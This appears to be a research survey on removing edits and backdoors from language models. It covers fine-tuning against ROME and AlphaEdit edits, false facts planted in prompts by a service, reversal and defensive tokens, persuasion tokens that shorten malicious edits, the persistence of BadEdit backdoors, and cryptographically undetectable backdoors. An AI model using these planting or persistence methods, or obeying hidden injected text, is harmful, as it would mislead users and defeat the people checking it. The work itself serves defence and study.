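Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, varied which layers of an edited GPT2-XL they trained. With an edit in layer 1, training only the layers after layer 40 preserved edited facts as well as it preserved facts from pretraining. They also put edits in layer 10 and trained five neighboring layers at a time. The edits survived worst when the trained layers were centered on layer 10 and better when they were farther away. Someone trying to remove an edit who knows roughly where it is should therefore include that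 part of the model in any training.

### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Wen and Zhang mainly asked whether a model forgets edited facts sooner than facts it learned in pretraining. They edited 50 facts that the model knew well and tracked 100 others that they left unedited. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT (in groups of ten), fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which, like MEND, trains a helper network to compute the weight change.

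They then fine-tuned each model until it reached a fixed score on its new task. The tasks for GPT2-XL were to model web text, complete true statements about other subjects, classify movie reviews, and follow instructions. To keep the training data from contradicting an edit, they removed any text that shared a key word with the edited prompt or its original answer.

Editing GPT2-XL reduced the share of pretrained facts it still answered correctly from 100 percent to about 80 percent. Fine-tuning hardly lowered that share any further, but it removed many of the edits. The same happened when they trained Llama 3 to follow instructions:

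| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 83% |
| MALMEN | 82% | 82% |

A model can be more confident in an edited fact than in pretrained ones and still lose the edited fact sooner during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, models edited with ROME assigned the edited object a probability above 99 percent, and assigned the right answers to pretrained facts about 60 percent on average. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many different wordings and stores them across many layers. An edit usually comes from one wording and changes a few layers.

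### What replaces a lost edit

Repairing an edited model requires restoring the original answer as well as removing the false one. Cheng and colleagues sort edits into four groups by whether they work before and after fine-tuning. Stable edits work both before and after, erased edits only before, emergent edits only after, and impossible edits at neither point. The researchers give examples of each group but no counts.

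Cheng and colleagues' three erased edits had different outcomes. One edit had changed the country where the television show *Savdhaan India* was created from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. In the second case, the original answer was "Paris", but the fine-tuned model answered "London". In the third, the unedited model had assigned the lichen family Ramalinaceae to Lamiales, and the edit changed this to Lecanorales. The fine-tuned model just repeated the name "Ramalinaceae". Cheng and colleagues say that models often fall back on a common answer of a similar kind.

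Wen and Zhang tracked the probabilities during fine-tuning and found that the original answer rarely returned. In one case, they used ROME to change GPT2-XL's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple, then trained the model on web text.

| Stage | Three most probable next words |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
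| After 0.4 epochs | Apple 30%, Intel 18%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13%, IBM 6% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Apple fell out of the top three answers by 1.6 epochs (passes through the training data), but Microsoft never returned to the top three. Across all 50 edits, most of the probability that the edited answers lost went to other answers of the same type, such as a different company or country.

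This may come from how ROME searches for its new value. Each step makes "Apple" more likely and pushes other words down, roughly in proportion to how likely they already are. Microsoft was the most likely answer, so the search pushes it down much harder than Intel. If fine-tuning then weakens the boost to Apple faster than it weakens the suppression of Microsoft, a company that the edit hardly suppressed, such as Intel, will become the most likely answer. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the replacement is so often a related answer.

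The experiment may also exaggerate the effect. Wen and Zhang removed all training text containing the original answer, so the model trained for two epochs on text that could mention Intel and Nokia but never Microsoft. That alone could have made the model less likely to answer "Microsoft".

Deleting the largest components of ROME-edited matrices in the same model usually brought the original answer back, whereas ordinary fine-tuning seldom did. This suggests that ROME is not good at erasing the old fact, although Wen and Zhang take the fine-tuning result to mean that it is.

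The success rate on CounterFact measures how often a model prefers the false object introduced by the edit to the original one. Unedited GPT2-XL prefers the false object in about 22 percent of records. After AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning, it did so in 19 to 22 percent, which is about its normal level. Llama 2 didn't recover in the same way. Its rate is 20 percent when unedited, but after AlphaEdit and full fine-tuning it was about 48 percent at every number of edits, which is close to chance.

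Fine-tuning can also produce emergent edits, in which an edit that had failed takes effect. In one example, a model edited to change Symeon of Polotsk's native language from Russian to French still answered "Russian", but it answered "French" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think that edits in the same batch can block one another, so fine-tuning that removes one edit may let another take effect. A model that passes a check for false facts before fine-tuning could therefore fail it afterward.

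Another kind of false belief faded in a similar way. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". They then trained it on its own solutions to programming tasks that didn't involve the phrase. In the two runs where the belief was weakly planted, the share of answers based on the misreading fell from 75 percent to 61 percent in one and 71 percent in the other. The model gave other wrong answers instead, and the share of correct answers stayed at about 4 percent.

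### Training on the correct facts

Fine-tuning restores a missing fact much faster when the training data states that fact than when it only covers the same domain. In a small test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a weight edit had suppressed a secret that a model had memorized. One to three training steps on the secret raised its probability above 90 percent, while fifty steps on general text from the same domain left it below 0.3 percent.

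Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared the two kinds of data on false facts such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They planted these facts through ordinary training on about 1,000 false statements per country, without a locate-then-edit method. In one study, they kept true statements about the same countries in the training data. They then trained the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for another 2,048 steps on geography text that left out those countries. Answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

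At the first check, after 512 steps and about half a million tokens of training on the true capitals, the model ranked the true capital above the false one in all 165 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B needed no more than 128,000 tokens, but Tian and Rizoiu ran this test only once per model. The correction also lasted through training on another 512,000 tokens of text that didn't contain the facts.

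These planted facts survived unrelated training much better than most locate-then-edit changes do. That fits Wen and Zhang's explanation, because the models learned the false capitals from many statements, and that training could adjust every layer. Someone repairing a model without knowing how an attacker planted a falsehood can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning will weaken it.

### What else the correction changes

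Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a corrected model could use the facts it had regained. They built a game with eight city cards, one of which names a country's capital. The model answers seven true-or-false questions about whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks a card from its answers. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

In one study, false statements had replaced the true ones. After corrective training, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 percent of games, down from between 81 and 94 percent before the correction. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4 percent of games after the same training.

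The main problem was that the corrected models answered "true" about half the time, whatever the right answer was. The training had restored the fact but damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question about it. False capitals were a smaller problem, since the game ended on a false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds.

The evidence for this damage is limited to three runs of one small model. In the study that had kept the true statements, correction lowered the win rate only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. Llama lost much of its skill at the game even when it had never learned the false capitals, so its loss is weak evidence of the effect of a false fact. Still, someone who repairs a model and checks only the corrected question could miss a serious side effect.

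A corrected model may also still accept the false answer when someone suggests it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways. They then replaced the answer in every wording and continued training. The models switched to the new answer and almost never produced the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they often still said yes, and they said yes to the new answer as well.

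Davidson and colleagues point out that the training data never marked the old answer as wrong. A model could therefore name Athens when asked where the Hellenic Army has its headquarters, and still agree with a user who says Glasgow. Corrective data should probably deny the false statement as well as assert the true one, and a test of the repair should cover both.

Corrective data can also teach too broad a rule. Chauhan and colleagues gave their model tasks involving "at most", with an answer key based on code written by a version of the model that didn't have the false belief. The model trained for three rounds on its own solutions that matched the key, with 155 to 448 examples per round across all topics. In four runs, its share of correct answers rose from 3–5 percent to 23–58 percent. In one run, three more rounds raised it to 88 percent.

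But the model also began to make a new mistake. When asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7 are at most 6, it sometimes counted the 7 and answered three. The old misreading of "at most 6" as "less than 6" would still give the correct answer, two, because 6 isn't in the list. After three rounds, the model overcounted in 18 to 38 percent of its answers to questions of this type.

Only 4 of the 10,924 examples used for correction included such a list. The fine-tuned counter-edits that Caddeo and colleagues tested also appear to have overcorrected, since they spread the original object to similar subjects. In both experiments, the training data contained only cases where the answer had to change, so adding related cases where it should stay the same might limit the problem.

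### When the repairer doesn't know what was changed

All of these corrections require a list of the false facts, or at least of their topics. Such a list may matter less when the damage is a general tendency. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a Qwen model on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat, and the model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A judge model rated 28.5 percent of the Qwen model's coherent answers as misaligned.

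Epifano then continued training for 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples:

| Training data | Misaligned answers afterward |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to some of the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |

Training on correct answers to new questions worked as well as training on corrections of the bad advice itself, so the repairer needed to know only the general subject of that advice. The two corrected models also fell short of the original in answer quality, scoring 10.5 and 12.8 points below its 85.5 out of 100 on medical questions kept out of training. Epifano leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training.

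The shortcut is unlikely to work for a single false fact, because true statements about other armies don't reveal where the Hellenic Army has its headquarters. Wen and Zhang's results also suggest this. Of their four fine-tuning tasks, the one that ROME's edits survived best used 3,000 true CounterFact statements about other subjects.

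## Reversing edits made through the prompt

An in-context edit adds text to the prompt without changing the model's weights, so the original model is intact. For example, a company might run a chatbot on another firm's model and insert a false statement before every question, while the user sees only the question and the answer. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to recover the answer the model would have given without the false statement.

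In one example, the hidden text gives a long series of demonstrations about other people's native languages, then falsely states that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English instead of French. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the editing method picks demonstrations that resemble the fact it is changing. In a sample of 100 prompts, the hidden text increased the average length from 8 tokens to 877, so the user's question made up less than 1 percent of the model's input.

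Stronger models accept such text too. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for malicious edits, found that GPT-4 adopted 93 percent of the false facts given to it this way and DeepSeek-R1 adopted 91 percent. Checking the model's hash or signature wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model itself is unchanged.

### Who can't just delete the text

Whoever assembles the prompt can fully restore the model's behavior by deleting the hidden text. A user who knows which model the service runs and has access to it elsewhere can ask it the question directly.

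Users who can reach the model only through the service still need another remedy, and the company that hosts the model may need one too. The host receives the whole prompt, but it can't easily tell a planted falsehood from text that the service has a good reason to add, such as a price list or recent news.

### Training a reversal token

A language model starts by looking up each token of the prompt in a table of vectors called embeddings. Youssef and colleagues add one or more new entries, called reversal tokens, to this table. These entries don't correspond to any word. Training changes only the new entries, each of which has 1,600 numbers in GPT2-XL.

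The reversal token goes after the hidden text and directly before the question. If a service puts its text before the user's message, the user could therefore position the token correctly by starting the message with it. This works only if the host has added the token to the model's vocabulary and the service passes it on. A malicious operator could remove the token or put the false text after the question.

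Training compares three probability distributions over the next word:

- P_o, when the model reads only the question
- P_r, when it reads the hidden text, the reversal token and the question
- P_n, when it reads the reversal token and the question

The loss is

L = KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

The first term rewards the token for canceling the hidden text. The second penalizes it for changing answers when there is nothing to cancel.

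Suppose that, when asked where the Hellenic Army's headquarters is, the model on its own gives Athens a probability of 0.8 and Glasgow 0.2, and the hidden text changes these to 0.01 and 0.99. An untrained token that had no effect would leave the first term at about 1.54. If training brings the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the first term falls to about 0.10. If the token also changes the probabilities for the question alone to 0.75 and 0.25, the second term adds less than 0.01.

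The trainer can easily obtain the target, P_o, by running the same model without the hidden text. Someone attempting a blind reversal of a weight edit has no such target.

### How often the original answer returns

Youssef and colleagues used 2,000 CounterFact edits, half for training and half for testing. The table shows average reversal accuracy over five training runs, with the best run in parentheses. Continuous tokens are the new entries described above, and discrete tokens are existing entries in the model's vocabulary.

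| Added before the question | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 continuous token | 57.8% (77.6%) | 79.5% (80.8%) | 82.4% (83.9%) |
| 10 continuous tokens | 71.6% (80.1%) | 82.5% (84.3%) | 84.4% (85.4%) |
| 1 discrete token | 18.2% (75.7%) | 15.1% (61.1%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| 10 discrete tokens | 31.6% (76.2%) | 42.3% (67.2%) | 0.6% (0.6%) |

On the two larger models, a single continuous token recovered about four in five original answers, and the training runs differed by about a point. Using ten tokens instead of one added 2 or 3 points. On GPT2-XL, the standard deviation across runs was 22 points for one token. A host could repeat the training and keep the best result, so the figures in parentheses are closer to what it would achieve.

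The first row is the only outside baseline. The study doesn't compare reversal tokens with a plain instruction such as "Ignore the text above", which a user could type without the host's help. That probably wouldn't work on GPT2-XL or GPT-J, which weren't trained to follow instructions, but it might work on a modern assistant.

Recovery is possible partly because the original answer often stays near the top of the model's predictions despite the hidden text. On GPT-J, it was still among the ten most probable next tokens for more than 60 percent of edited prompts.

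### Searching for a token that already exists

A continuous token requires a change to the model's vocabulary. A discrete token would be more practical, because anyone who can write a prompt could include it. Youssef and colleagues search for one in three steps:

1. They start from the embedding of an existing token and train it to cancel hidden text, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They assume that the entries that move most anyway control whether the model uses earlier text.
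2. They train a new embedding with a penalty for straying from the vocabulary as a whole. The penalty is weak on the entries they identified in the first step.
3. They take the ten vocabulary tokens nearest to the result, judged mainly on those same entries, and keep the one with the lowest loss on a validation set.

The table's averages for discrete tokens combine runs that recovered most answers with runs that recovered almost none. In four of the five single-token runs on GPT2-XL, the search settled on tokens such as "Henry" and "UCLA", which recovered about 4 percent of answers. In the fifth, it found the special marker that signals the start of a new text, which recovered 76 percent. The same thing happened on GPT-J, where the marker recovered 61 percent.

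The published GPT2-XL sequences of five, seven or ten tokens follow this pattern too. Those containing the marker recovered at least 68 percent of answers, and the others recovered less than 6 percent. The marker helped less reliably on GPT-J. On Llama 3.1, no discrete token worked, and neither did the marker when the researchers tried it directly. They suggest that Llama may have been trained differently.

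When the KL terms were removed, the search recovered almost nothing on any model. Without the penalty for straying from the vocabulary, average accuracy fell from 43 to 3 percent on GPT-J but rose from 38 to 47 percent on GPT2-XL. The search may therefore be unnecessary on GPT2-XL, where just trying the start marker would have worked as well.

Youssef and colleagues studied how the marker, a reversal token, works inside GPT2-XL. Hidden text cut the model's attention to the question to 15 percent of its usual level, and the marker raised it to 38 percent. The hidden text also made the model settle on its answer by layer 29 of 48. With the marker, the model kept refining its answer until the last layer, as it does on an ordinary prompt.

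### The effect on prompts that nobody edited

A reversal token should leave the answer alone when there is no hidden text. These are the average shares of unedited prompts on which the next token stayed the same:

| Type of token | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 84.3% | 86.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete | 74.6% | 69.7% | 75.7% |

Even the continuous tokens changed 9 to 16 percent of ordinary answers. On Llama 3.1, the discrete tokens changed about a quarter of ordinary answers and reversed almost no edits.

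Youssef and colleagues suggest adding the token only when a detector suspects an edit. Their detector is a simple classifier that uses the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. On Llama 3.1, it caught 86 percent of edited prompts, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 21 percent of unedited ones. If the detector's mistakes are independent of the token's, using the two together would change only about 2 percent of ordinary answers. It would also recover about 72 percent of edited answers, compared with 84 percent if the token were always present.

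These figures don't include a more serious side effect. A token that makes the model ignore a planted falsehood would probably also make it ignore the service's legitimate instructions, a document the user had pasted in, or the earlier part of a conversation. A host that inserted the token before every question could therefore break many services that run on its model. The test couldn't measure the effect on useful earlier text because its unedited prompts contained nothing before the token except the start of the prompt.

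*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a related method that tries to avoid this drawback. It places about five trained embeddings at the start of the input. Half of the training examples contain injected instructions, so the embeddings are trained to make the model ignore those instructions and still respond normally when there are none. The developer of the service decides whether to add the embeddings, so they can protect against text that an outsider inserts but not against a dishonest developer, who can leave them out.

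### Other kinds of hidden text

The main results cover only one format of hidden text. Youssef and colleagues also tried continuous tokens on MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-step questions. MQuAKE has no demonstrations, so the hidden text only listed false answers. In the published example, the hidden text ends with the user's exact question and the false answer.

Average reversal accuracy was 96 percent on GPT2-XL and almost 100 percent on GPT-J, but only 64 percent on Llama 3.1. The researchers think the multi-step edits make it harder for larger models to resist the false answer. The near-perfect scores may be partly due to the measure, which checks only the next token. If GPT-J starts most of its answers to these questions with the same token, such as a line break, that token is easy to match.

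An attacker can also make the hidden text much shorter. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* uses the same training idea for the opposite purpose. It trains embeddings that go on either side of a new fact to reproduce the model's output under the full set of demonstrations. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average prompt from 959 tokens to 58 and was at least as effective. Even with 100 other edits between an edit and the question, Llama 3 still preferred the new answer on every editing prompt.

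The paper warns that shorter prompts could make prompt injection easier and cites reversal tokens and DefensiveTokens as work on that risk, but it doesn't test either defense against persuasion tokens. For now, an attacker who controls only the text of a prompt can't use persuasion tokens unless the host has added them to the model's vocabulary. A host might add them so that its customers can make edits with shorter prompts.

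### A less favorable verdict

Mao and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in May 2026. In what they call a preliminary analysis, they applied the reversal method of Youssef and colleagues to in-context edits and used the same measure, agreement with the original model's output. They found that recovery was partial, unstable and sensitive to the prompting strategy, and that it worked best on larger models.

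The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Youssef and colleagues also got better and steadier results on larger models, and their discrete tokens were extremely unstable. Their main figure of more than 80 percent comes from continuous tokens on GPT-J and Llama 3.1, the most favorable part of their results. If they had given more weight to discrete tokens or to GPT2-XL, they would have reached a conclusion much like the later study's.

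The choice of models and prompts could explain some of the remaining difference. All the open models in the benchmark except GPT2-XL are chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, while the earlier study apparently used no chat models. About 70 percent of the benchmark's 6,863 test cases come from MQuAKE, the dataset on which recovery had already dropped to 64 percent with Llama 3.1.

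The hidden text was also less effective in the benchmark even before any reversal. It made the chat version of Llama 3 give the false answer to 60 percent of single-step questions, whereas in the earlier study it changed the next token on at least 97 percent of prompts. In describing the reversal test, Mao and colleagues don't specify which of their datasets they used or whether the tokens were continuous or discrete, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered most.

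Mao and colleagues also write that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model, but they don't report trying to reverse one. Their experiments with ROME and MEMIT measured how often the edits worked, what side effects they had, and whether a classifier could detect them. Their judgment is too pessimistic for ROME, because deleting the largest components of the edited matrix usually restores the original answer. It is more accurate for AlphaEdit on Llama 3, where this method works less well.

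## Edits that resist removal

An edit to a model's weights can resist one repair method, but another may remove it easily. No edit resists every repair, because restoring reference weights removes any change made since the weights were saved, even one that an attacker has camouflaged.

AlphaEdit's edits are hard to reverse by deleting components. On GPT2-XL, this requires deleting about 30 percent of the components in each edited matrix, compared with less than 1 percent for ROME's edits. But *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 with LoRA on unrelated questions cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93 to 50 percent.

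People who download a model are more likely to fine-tune it than to decompose its weight matrices, so an attacker gains most from an edit that survives fine-tuning. The best evidence for such edits comes from those that plant a hidden behavior rather than a false fact.

### BadEdit after clean fine-tuning

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in GPT2-XL and GPT-J by adapting a locate-then-edit method. When the prompt contained the trigger, a rare string of letters, the models called positive film reviews negative, classified news stories as sports, gave "Hungarian" as a person's native language, or expressed dislike of whatever topic the user raised.

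The researchers then trained the edited models on clean data. For the two classification tasks, they adjusted every weight over three passes through the full training set, which for film reviews contains 67,349 examples. For the other two tasks, they trained the models on a general collection of instructions and answers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's output.

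| Planted behavior | Later training | GPT2-XL, before → after | GPT-J, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews called negative | Clean film reviews | 100% → 100% | 100% → 89% |
| News filed under sports | Clean news stories | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |
| Native language "Hungarian" | General instructions | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Dislike of the topic | General instructions | 96% → 83% | 97% → 84% |

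Even the largest loss was only about 15 points. Factual edits made by ROME fade much faster, and Wen and Zhang found that only 37 percent survived instruction training in Llama 3. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly because clean training data would almost never contain them, so such training does not directly target the response. That can't be the whole explanation, since Wen and Zhang also kept the edited facts out of their training data. Another possible reason is that BadEdit uses 15 examples with different contexts, whereas a factual edit usually uses one wording. Neither study compares the two kinds of edit directly.

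The comparison with older attacks is limited by its small training set. When Li and colleagues planted the film-review backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15 examples, clean training cut its success from 74 to 22 percent on GPT2-XL and from 95 percent to zero on GPT-J. But attackers who use fine-tuning normally have thousands of examples, and the paper doesn't report how long a backdoor trained on that many would last. Li and colleagues also planted BadEdit in Llama 2 and Falcon models, but they report results after fine-tuning only for the older GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

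### Later tests of persistence

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, repeated the film-review attack on three small, newer models. They fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on programming and math problems mixed with more clean reviews. These are BadEdit's attack success rates:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After clean reviews | After programming and math |
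|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that BadEdit is weak on these models but persists almost perfectly. The claim about persistence does not hold for the smallest model, where in their results the attack lost about a quarter of its effect.

A more basic problem is that the task has only two labels, and about half of the reviews are negative anyway. If the attack's target was again "negative" and the researchers counted every triggered review, a model with no backdoor would also score about 50 percent. Cui and colleagues say they followed the original setup for BadEdit, but they don't report a score for a clean model. Li and colleagues' clean models scored below 1 percent on both classification tasks. The later figures might therefore show a weak backdoor that lasts, or hardly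 any backdoor at all.

Cui and colleagues also designed their own attack to survive fine-tuning. They install it by training rather than editing, and it still succeeded on at least 99 percent of triggered prompts after both rounds of fine-tuning. When they left the film reviews out of the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack's success rate fell to 67 percent, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell, from 94 to 81 percent. With the reviews included, accuracy was 88 percent and the attack succeeded every time. Training a model to keep a skill may therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to that skill.

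The same model was easier to defend while it was running. A detector that monitors its internal activity flagged 99 percent of triggered prompts, but also 10 percent of clean ones.

### Removing a backdoor without breaking the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares several repairs on 17 models with backdoors added by fine-tuning. A repaired model passes if the attack succeeds on fewer than 10 percent of triggered prompts, two measures of accuracy stay within 5 points, and perplexity stays within 5 percent.

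| Repair | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | – |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 99% | 87% | 0 |
| Targeted weight edit | 14% | 82% | 14 |
| Guarded version of the weight edit | 4% | 87% | 9 |
| Edit aimed at a random token | 65% | 84% | 0 |
| Subtracting a sycophancy vector | 3% | 67% | 0 |

Clean fine-tuning had almost no effect. Subtracting a sycophancy vector, a direction linked to telling users what they want to hear, produced the lowest attack success of all the methods but lowered accuracy by 20 points. The guarded edit met the attack and accuracy criteria on 15 models, but six of those failed the perplexity criterion.

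In the random-token control, an edit aimed at the wrong token still cut attack success by about a third, so a drop in attack success doesn't prove that a repair has located the backdoor.

Three models raised the targeted edit's average to 14 percent. The other 14 ended below 10 percent, so these three must have averaged roughly 30 percent or more. With only 17 models, the method's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 96 percent. The targeted edit also relied on a clean model for comparison. When the researchers used the base model instead, only 11 of the 17 passed.

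A repair can also weaken a model's safety training. In one test from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), removing the internal direction associated with a backdoor increased harmful responses by 14 points. A version of the repair designed to protect the model's refusals reduced that increase to about 6 points. Editing the early layers as well eliminated the backdoor and cut the increase to about 2 points, but it raised the loss of general capability from 0.2 percent to between 3.5 and 4.1 percent.

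### Why passing tests is not enough

A tester can check whether a false fact has been repaired by asking the model about it. Checking whether a backdoor has been removed is harder if the tester doesn't know the trigger. Prompts without the trigger reveal little, because the model responded to them normally even before the repair. On an unrelated test, GPT2-XL with a BadEdit backdoor answered 44.3 percent of questions exactly right, compared with 44.5 percent for the clean model. A repair that did nothing would leave that score unchanged and so appear to have worked.

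Testing more random prompts doesn't rule out a hidden trigger. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no bad output, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind would produce it. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and can insert the trigger whenever it is useful.

Even a tester who knows the trigger can misjudge a repair by changing the wording of the test. When Li and colleagues replaced the label "Negative" with "Bad", the attack's success rate on GPT2-XL fell from 100 to 61 percent without any repair. A tester who changed the label while applying a repair could wrongly credit the repair with that drop.

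The best evidence of removal is that the weights match a trusted copy from before the attack. Without such a copy, a repairer who knows the trigger should test it in many contexts and wordings, before and after the repair, and compare the results with a clean model's. The repairer should also check general ability and refusals, and repeat the trigger tests after any further fine-tuning, since training can bring out an edit that seemed inactive.

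If the trigger is unknown, a second team could plant backdoors in copies of a similar model and see whether the repairer removes them without being told the triggers. Success would show that the method works on backdoors like those, but the suspect model could still have one, because its attacker may have used a different kind.

### Working out the trigger from examples

A defender may obtain triggered prompts from an incident or from people hired to attack the model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asked whether such examples are enough to reconstruct the rule that determines which prompts are triggers. Kaneko's proof covers attackers who pass the rule to the model only through training labels.

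If an attacker can make a model follow a rule by training it on labeled examples, a defender with equally many representative examples can learn the rule by the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use this procedure to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn with it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 percent. When the rule depended on a combination of all 16 numbers, both stayed near chance, at about 50 percent.

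Kaneko also started from the backdoored model alone and used an existing search method to find likely triggers. This worked as well as having correctly labeled examples when the rule required one or two particular strings, but when it required ten, most attempts failed within 10,000 examples. The search also used the malicious response as its target, and a real defender may not know that response.

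The proof doesn't cover changes made directly to the weights, so it gives no guarantee about edits. That matters little for BadEdit, whose trigger is a single word or short phrase that anyone could spot in a few examples, though the examples are hard to get. But an attacker who can write to the weights could also use trigger rules that nobody can feasibly work out.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

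*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a mechanism in the classifier that lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

Their first theorem applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether certain details of the application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the result the signer wants. Otherwise, it gives the same result as the original.

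Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even by reading the weights. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check, so the backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can only submit inputs and see the results.

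The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee but applies to far fewer models. It covers two simple designs: random Fourier features, in which training adjusts only the output layer on top of a layer of random weights, and a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers.

No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof for the first design assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the proof for the second assumes the same of the planted clique problem. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors can survive further training.

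The signature backdoor usually survives gradient-based training. On any input without a valid signature, the signature check has no effect on the output, even if its weights change slightly. Training on such inputs therefore produces no gradient to change those weights. A similar effect probably helps BadEdit's backdoor persist, although its trigger has no cryptographic protection.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent can't change at all. The attacker adds redundancy, so that changing any one weight leaves the output as it was. The threat to a defender is limited, because a customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would quickly notice that nothing happened. The proof also relies on outputs that are either 0 or 1, so it doesn't carry over directly to a language model's probabilities.

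### Removing what nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 23 + 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 23 + 60, which is 83, and for 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The program then adds 83 and 85 to get 168, or 68 modulo 100, which is the right answer.

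All three calls are correct about 61 percent of the time, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Someone who had sabotaged only the sum 23 + 45 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a machine learning defense as secure if its output is essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied. The defense must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could train a new one instead.

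The theorems let the attacker choose the supplied model but not the correct answers. They have two main conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a few trusted samples. The correct answers must also follow a certain kind of pattern, and the defender usually has to assume that they do.

#### Functions with a few large terms

One theorem concerns functions of yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of terms, each of which multiplies some of the inputs together. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. Examples include small decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The theorem also assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

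For the function 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂x₃ with τ = 0.5, the theorem allows the supplied model a mean squared error of up to (τ/6)², or about 0.007. That error can shift each weight by at most τ/3, or about 0.17. The two real terms therefore keep weights of at least 0.33 in the supplied model, and every other term has a weight of at most 0.17.

The defender can efficiently find the large terms by querying the model, then discard the model and estimate the terms' weights from trusted samples. This produces a complete new model that doesn't depend on the backdoor. An attacker can't add a term to the list or hide one without making the model too inaccurate to pass the first accuracy check.

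#### Straight lines and polynomials

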